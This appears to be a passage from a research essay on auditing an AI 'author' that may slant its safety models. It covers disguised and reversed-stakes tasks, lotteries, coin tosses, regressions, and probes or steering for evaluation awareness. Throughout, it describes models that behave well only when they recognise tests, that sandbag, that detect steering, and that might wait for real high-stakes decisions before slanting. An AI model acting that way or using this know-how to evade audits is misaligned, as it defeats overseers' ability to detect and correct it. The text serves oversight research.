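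These edits differ from the changes in both replay experiments. Lim and Neo added new material after the real session, but the auditor has to alter the existing material in several places. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much this kind of editing makes a task recognisable as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a distantly related experiment, in which rewriting the standing instructions in a set of transcripts lowered open models' AUROC for recognising tests by at most 0.10, and usually by less than 0.05. The light rewrite did little to disguise tests, but the experiment didn't measure how much editing makes a real task look like one.

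Editing only one task in each pair is risky even if the edits are good. A slanted author might recognise the edited retention tasks and model them honestly, but still slant the untouched approval tasks. That would halve the gap between the two, so the auditor would need four times as many pairs. An honest author could also look slanted if it becomes more cautious whenever a task seems odd. It might write 3% in the real approval task and 4% in the edited retention task, as an author that favours the AI controller would.

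The auditor can protect against this false accusation by starting half of her pairs from real approval requests and half from real retention requests. Any extra caution in the edited tasks then raises c for the conventional controller in half the pairs and for the AI controller in the other half, so it cancels in the average. She could also make a similar number of harmless edits, such as changing names and dates, to the task she would otherwise leave alone. Both tasks would then look about equally suspicious, but she would lose the main advantage of replay, which is that the author reads a genuine request.

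Auditors can't test some decisions by replaying past requests, because no past request involved them. For example, a plant's past requests won't include one about who should control a national power grid. OpenAI also doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Realism against purpose

Making an audit task more realistic can also stop it from testing what it was meant to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had LLM judges score, from 0 to 1, how well each audit carried out its original instruction. Critique refinement lowered the average for GPT-5.5 from 0.88 to 0.73. On Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of criticism raised the win rate from 9% to 34% but lowered this score from 0.89 to 0.79. The gain in realism remained when the researchers looked only at scenarios that had stayed close to their instructions, so the lower scores do not account for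 it.

In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the original version, it found falsified records and alerted the regulator even though managers had ordered it to stand down. In the more realistic version, emissions had not broken any limit, the manager was available and nobody told it to stand down. GPT-5.5 behaved well, but it never faced the choice the scenario was meant to test. Similarly, in several of Lim and Neo's runs meant to test whether a model would use a colleague's password, the model never came across the password.

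The problem with GPT-5.5 was its work as a critic. About 9% of its critiques took the audit's specific purpose into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When the researchers made Opus 4.8 the critic and kept GPT-5.5 in its other roles, the audits followed their instructions more closely.

A critic of the sensor task could do the same kind of damage with sensible advice. It might point out that a real client would specify c = 3% from a company standard, or that a real safety limit would leave a wider margin. Either change would make the task more believable but remove the author's opportunity to slant c. Before anyone revises the text, the auditor therefore has to require that the evidence on c stay the same in both tasks, that the author choose the value, and that the limit stay inside the disputed range. She should reject any revision that breaks one of these requirements, however realistic.

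She also has to choose a critic. A copy of the author knows best what would make the author suspicious, but it would be helping to design its own audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that this creates an opportunity for collusion, though they saw no sign of it.

Writing many tasks and keeping the most convincing ones is less effective than it seems. When Ahlqvist and colleagues selected the most realistic of several attempts on Opus 4.8, the selected tasks had a win rate of 4.6% on the comparisons used to choose them. On new comparisons, their win rate was 1.6%, no better than ordinary Petri. An auditor who selects tasks this way has to measure their realism again on new comparisons.

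### An experiment for modelling tasks

An organisation with a store of real modelling requests could measure what editing costs. It would prepare four versions of each task:

- the real request, unchanged
- the same request with new names and dates but the same stakes, with about as many edits as a reversal needs
- the request with the stakes reversed
- an invented request on the same subject, with no real documents

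A judge would read one version at a time, without any model's reply, and rate how likely it is to be a test. The difference in ratings between the unchanged and renamed versions would show the effect of editing in general, and the difference between the renamed and reversed versions would show the effect of reversing the stakes. The invented version would show how much the real documents had helped. No judge should see two versions of the same request, because fakes are easier to spot side by side. The judges should include a copy of the author and a model from another company.

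With about 260 requests, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.05. Reducing the margin to 0.03 would take about 710 requests. If an engineer needs half a day to reverse each request, reversing 260 would take her about six months. An LLM could write the edits much faster, but its style might make them recognizable.

The average can hide a small group of real tasks that no audit task can imitate. The researchers should therefore also report how many real requests the judge rated as more genuine than almost every reversed one, and look for what those requests have in common.

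The same experiment should check that the reversed tasks still work, by having engineers review them and by planting a slant in some copies of the author. Repeating the experiment after light, moderate and heavy revision would show how much realism the auditor can gain before the pairs stop detecting the planted slant.

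## Which audits do not depend on disguise?

The auditor does not need a disguise if every task she examines is or could become real work, because the author then has no audit task to recognise. She can draw lots after the author delivers its models, toss a coin between two real proposals, or compare models that the author has already written for real decisions. Alternatively, she can keep her disguised tasks and examine the author's internals for signs that it has recognised them.

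### Drawing lots after delivery

Suppose a plant needs a model of the sealed sensor unit in its proposed AI controller. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. She gives the real request to four copies of the author and tells each copy that the plant will use one of the four models, picked at random.
2. Each copy delivers its model, and she records its value of c, the share of sensor failures that affect both sensors at once.
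3. Only then does she draw lots, using a source of chance that the author can't predict or influence.
4. The plant uses the winning model, and the auditor keeps the other three for comparison.

Each copy writes its model before anyone knows whether the plant will use it or only the auditor will read it, so an author can't slant its real work while modeling honestly in audits. The auditor also gets repeated runs of a real request without inventing a plant.

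The timing comes from an older idea, the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an AI system that can only answer questions, but might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true result, scores the answer and rewards the oracle. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down without a reward before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is

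R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is not, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it has no reason to influence them. Its best answer is the value it would expect F to have if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causes, in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward.

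Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 when the network's forecast of 6 was published. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts, because it was forecasting the profit each company would have made if no forecast had been published.

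The audit lottery has the same timing as the oracle but a different incentive. The oracle gains only when nobody reads its answer, whereas a slanted author gains only when the plant uses its model. If the plant uses the model with probability q and the author gains B when a slanted model is used, the expected gain from slanting is qB. A lottery with four copies reduces this to B/4 but doesn't remove it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that plans as if its answers would be hidden, even though nobody hides them. An auditor can't rely on this because she doesn't control how the author plans.

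She also can't easily copy the oracle's reward, because someone would have to find the true value of c. To distinguish 2.5% from 3.7% with the error rates used earlier, the scorer would need to check about 1,700 failures of one sensor to see how often the other failed too. At one failure per thousand demands, this would take about 1.7 million demands. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit their oracle to questions that an automatic system can mark.

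Experimental economists use lotteries in a similar way. They may ask a volunteer to make 30 choices and then pay her for one of them, picked at random. She has a reason to take every choice seriously, but each has only a one in 30 chance of affecting her pay.

Copies of an AI author may not respond to the lower odds as authors making 30 separate choices would. If a copy expects the other three to choose as it does, it can expect the winning model to be slanted whichever copy wins. The lottery would then not discourage the slant, but the slant would still be large enough for the auditor to find. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a related problem with their oracle. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

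A lottery alone doesn't reverse the stakes, because the real decision determines which controller a low c helps. The auditor could vary the odds, for example by giving two copies a 45% chance of use and the other two a 5% chance. But if the copies with better odds choose a different c, they may only be taking more care over work that is more likely to matter. The lottery also doesn't protect the plant from a slanted model, which may still be chosen.

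### Tossing a coin between two real proposals

To reverse the stakes without inventing anything, the auditor needs two real decisions that depend on the same evidence. The argument for this design and for the regression that follows it rests on reasoning and illustrative numbers, not on a trial with AI authors.

Suppose a plant is deciding whether to install an AI controller on one production line and whether to keep the conventional controller on another. Both controllers use the same type of sealed sensor unit. The plant will ask the AI author to model the unit for one decision and the plant's own engineers for the other.

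1. The auditor settles which documents the author will receive.
2. She tosses a coin to choose which proposal the author's model will judge.
3. She tells the author the result.
4. The plant uses the author's model for that proposal and the engineers' model for the other.

Everything the author reads is true, and its model has real consequences. A coin flip decided whether a low c would help the AI controller, so honest authors should choose about the same c on average after heads as after tails. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using chance in a similar way for answers that nobody can mark directly. To judge an oracle's choice of research project, they would fund that project and another picked at random, then compare the results.

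This honesty somewhat reduces the audit's statistical power, because each plant provides only one value of c and differences between plants no longer cancel as they do within a reversed pair. Suppose these differences add a variance of 0.32 on the logarithmic scale, as much as each of the two kinds of noise assumed earlier. The auditor would then need about 103 plants in each group, or 206 in total, instead of 69 pairs, to detect the same illustrative slant.

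She could get a pair from each plant by combining the coin with a lottery. One copy learns that its model will judge the AI controller if drawn, and another learns that its model will judge the conventional controller if drawn. The plant uses the drawn model as promised and leaves the other decision to its engineers. If even odds don't weaken the slant, 69 plants are enough. If they halve it, she needs 274, more than with the coin alone. The combination needs fewer plants than the coin alone only if the author keeps at least 58% of its slant at even odds.

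The auditor also has to decide how much to tell the author. If the author learns that a coin chose the proposal, it may realise that someone is studying it, model honestly in those decisions and slant the rest. She can avoid this without saying anything false by naming the proposal and leaving out the coin. With the lottery she has to mention the draw, so the plant would need to use lotteries for most of its decisions to avoid revealing which ones are audited.

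The main limitation is that the plant must be willing to accept either use of the author's model. The plant may flip a coin to decide who models which controller, but both controllers must still get a safety check. If the plant trusts its engineers much more than the author, it may reasonably refuse to leave the riskier decision to chance. Some decisions also have no suitable partner. For example, a country with one national grid is unlikely to have two proposals for it that use the same equipment, favour opposite sides and can safely swap reviewers.

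### Reversals that already exist in real work

Over several years, an author may model the same kind of sensor unit for many decisions. In some of them a low c will help an AI controller, and in others it will help the conventional controller. The auditor can look for a slant in these past models with a regression:

log c = a + βD + γX + noise

D is 1 if a low c helps the AI controller, −1 if a low c hurts it, and 0 if no decision depends on c. X describes the system, for example whether the two sensors have separate wiring. If the author favours AI controllers, β will be negative, equal to −b in the earlier notation. Someone who hasn't seen the author's values of c should assign D, so that those values can't influence the coding.

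Suppose the auditor has 200 past models. A low c helps the AI controller in 120 of them, where the typical value of c is 2.5%, and hurts it in the other 80, where the typical value is 3.7%. Before she adjusts for any features of the systems, β is about −0.2. With the same noise as in the coin-toss example, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in the suspected direction about three times in 1,000.

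But the systems may really differ. Suppose separate wiring halves the true value of c, and 70% of the AI controllers have it compared with 30% of the conventional ones. An honest author would choose values of c that are typically 1.3 times as high when a low c hurts the AI controller. This is about 70% of the gap the illustrative slant would produce, measured on a logarithmic scale. The auditor could therefore easily accuse an honest author of slanting the values.

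If the auditor knows which systems have separate wiring, she can include the wiring in X and compare systems with the same wiring, but she can't do this for differences that nobody recorded. An author that favours the AI controller might describe its wiring as better separated than it is, and then choose a low c to match. Adjusting for the author's description would hide this slant as well as remove the innocent differences. The descriptions in X should therefore come from engineers who don't know what she is testing.

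The most convincing comparison uses the same type of sealed unit in both kinds of controller, much as the bank studies compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower. It is still imperfect, because one controller's cabinet may be hotter or damper than the other's.

The auditor could also check how many estimates of joint failure fall just below the safety limit of 0.00005. Engineers design systems to pass, so she should expect some clustering there. If the clustering is much stronger for AI controllers than for similar conventional ones, she should look at those models more closely, including assumptions other than c.

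The regression needs no extra runs and no deception, and it can include decisions that are too important to imitate. But it needs many models that share an assumption. A single decision about a national grid adds only one value, so an author that slants nothing else will probably go undetected. An author that knows about the regression could also move its slant from c to assumptions that appear only once.

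### Reading recognition inside the model

If the auditor still needs invented tasks, she could try to measure whether the author recognises them. The author's unprompted remarks about being tested are a poor guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked after a task, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

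An LLM represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. To build a simple linear probe, researchers collect activations from prompts that describe a test and from similar prompts that describe real use. They average each group and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They then score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

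In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B. The best one separated test contexts from real use with an AUROC of 0.829. They chose a different probe for further work because it generalised better. It scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a rule based only on prompt length. When applied to four collections of deception tests, it classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the collection. Those tests may have looked artificial to the model, although the probe could also have been responding to their formatting.

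In August 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* extended the method to six open-weight models. The researchers built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a test or real use. They then checked whether the probes could distinguish honesty-test prompts from real chats. At its best layer, every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7, but at some other layers, particularly in the Olmo models, the probes did worse than guessing (below 0.5).

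The probe scores correlated only weakly with the models' stated awareness of being tested. On 1,000 prompts from the honesty test, the correlation was at most 0.19 at any layer. For four of the six models, directions chosen at random reached a higher peak correlation. The researchers therefore can't use the models' statements to confirm that the probes measure recognition. The probes may still measure it, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

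The probes may partly be measuring the format of the prompt. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, then rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions. The probe wrongly classified 94.5% of these as tests. Training it on tests and real requests in both formats reduced the error to 7.2%. The experiment covered only one small model, but an auditor can take the same approach by training her probe on real and invented modelling requests that have the same layout, length and kinds of documents.

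The *Model Organism* experiment tested such methods on a specially trained model that prints a section sign (§) when it recognises a test. The researchers checked whether each method could predict the sign before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the words that the activations were pushing the model towards, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. Even the best version of each method was unreliable.

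| Method | Median AUROC of the best version, over four sets of prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Word-based score | 0.717 |
| Second model | 0.632 |

On one of the four sets, none of these methods did detectably better than guessing. The researchers had built the methods on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, which may have made detection harder. But the retrained model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as the format of exam questions, so a subtler form of recognition could be even harder to detect.

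Using a probe to discard the pairs that the author has recognised may do little or nothing to reduce the number of pairs an auditor needs. Suppose the author recognises half of the pairs and models those honestly. Without a probe, the auditor needs 274 pairs to catch the illustrative slant. If a probe separates recognised pairs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.7, and she discards the half with the highest scores, about 36% of the remaining pairs are still recognised. She then needs 165 remaining pairs, so she has to start with 330. With an AUROC of 0.83, she has to start with 244. These calculations are optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues measured how well a probe separates tests from real use, not how well it detects recognition.

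The auditor can make better use of the probe by keeping every pair and comparing the gaps. If the author's slant is large when the probe score is low and disappears when the score is high, the author may be modelling honestly when it suspects a test. The auditor also needs access to the author's activations, which outside testers often lack. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for such access because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests of behaviours such as deception.

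### Suppressing recognition

Researchers can also steer an AI system by adding a direction to its activations while it works, such as one that points from "test" towards "real use". If this makes the system treat an audit task as real, the auditor doesn't need a perfect disguise.

The *Model Organism* paper describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to add notes about data types to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Steering the model towards real use made it add fewer notes. The same steering direction had mixed success on the model that prints a section sign. On a general-knowledge test, it reduced the share of answers with the sign only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the share to 0.1%.

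Nguyen and colleagues also found that prompting worked better than steering. They instructed Llama to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with more specific internal features recovered up to 25%, but one feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so the improvement may have had little to do with recognising tests. Adding a sentence suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%. In an audit that sentence would be false, and it might not work on an AI author that had learned to disregard such claims.

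Steering has also changed the behaviour of models that nobody had trained or told to act differently in tests. According to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly when it inhibited the model's internal signs of test awareness. The model cooperated more with harmful instructions and misuse, but results on other tests changed little. Anthropic noted that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also do this in real use, and steering would make it look worse than it is.

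*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no increase in self-preservation when researchers suppressed test awareness in two models. They couldn't do the same with Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed the highest test awareness in their sample (42.6%) and little self-preservation (12.7%), so they couldn't tell whether it behaved well in general or only when it suspected a test.

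A change in behaviour under steering is hard to interpret because steering can affect more than the model's recognition of a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* examined this in the open model QwQ-32B. The researchers found the neurons that were most or least active when the model wrote about being tested, and held their activity at its usual level for other text. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, but it also refused fewer harmful requests. About half of the fall in refusals came from the intervention's direct effect on refusal. The missing remarks about tests explained at most 4% to 10%, and all other internal changes, including any loss of unspoken awareness, explained the remaining 39% to 47%.

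A reversed pair partly protects the auditor from such side effects, because a general loss of caution cancels out between the two tasks. She can run each pair with and without steering and see whether the gap grows. Under the illustrative numbers, 69 pairs would be enough to find a slant that the author hides completely without steering and shows in full with it. Running each pair twice doubles the number of runs, but it cancels the noise from each plant's description. Side effects that differ between the two tasks would not cancel. For example, if steering weakened the author's liking for AI controllers, the auditor could miss the slant.

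If the gap doesn't grow, the steering may have failed, because the author may stop mentioning tests but still recognise them. thezvi notes that steering had much less effect on Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness than on its remarks. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also argues that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for, so steering can reduce the total number of remarks about tests without reducing the kind that affects behaviour.

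An author might also notice the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when researchers had added a direction to their activations. The best detected 95.5% of these changes and raised no false alarms. Before this training, the models had reported at most about 8%, so ordinary authors probably notice steering only rarely. Detecting steering didn't help the trained models resist it, but an author that notices it has learned that someone is experimenting on it.

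### What deceiving an AI author costs

Some people object to disguised audits because developers may later need AI systems to believe what they say. A developer might want to ask an author whether it objects to a task, promise it something in return for admitting a slant, or warn it about a real emergency. An author that has learned how often its clients and plants are invented may treat such a message as another test. Later models could learn this from published accounts of audits in their training data. The false sentence that worked so well on Llama would then become less useful each time auditors relied on it, even when it was true.

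Deception may also harm the AI systems themselves. Nobody knows whether they have interests that can be harmed, but if they do, an auditor should have a better reason than convenience for deceiving them.

An auditor can announce the policy and keep only the individual tests secret. She could tell every copy of the author that about 5% of its modelling tasks are invented, without saying which. Houston's analysts and the LIGO and Virgo scientists worked under such policies. The announcement doesn't help the author identify the audit tasks, but it may make the author more careful in all its work, since any task could be a test. An invented plant is still fictional, but the author knows that it will sometimes be given one.

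The policy would also need to set aside some messages in which developers never lie. Suppose 95% of tasks are real, and all of them include the sentence "this task is real". If every audit task includes it too, the chance that a task with the sentence is real stays at 95%. If one audit task in ten includes it, the chance rises to 99.5%. If no audit task includes it, the author can rely on it completely, but any task without it must be an audit. The auditor therefore can't include the sentence in ordinary modelling tasks, but she can reserve honest messages for other matters, such as promises to the author and questions about its objections.

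The author still needs a reason to believe the announcement. Developers could build trust by keeping their promises and by publishing old audit tasks, so that outsiders could check whether the stated rate was right and whether any reserved message had been false. But later authors would also learn from the published tasks what audit tasks look like. Steering makes trust harder to build, because an author that knows developers can suppress its suspicion has less reason to rely on its own sense that a message is sincere.

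Even a trusted honest channel would have to omit some important facts. If an AI is waiting for a real decision about a national grid before it slants its world model, it would know to start once a reliable message confirmed that the decision was real.
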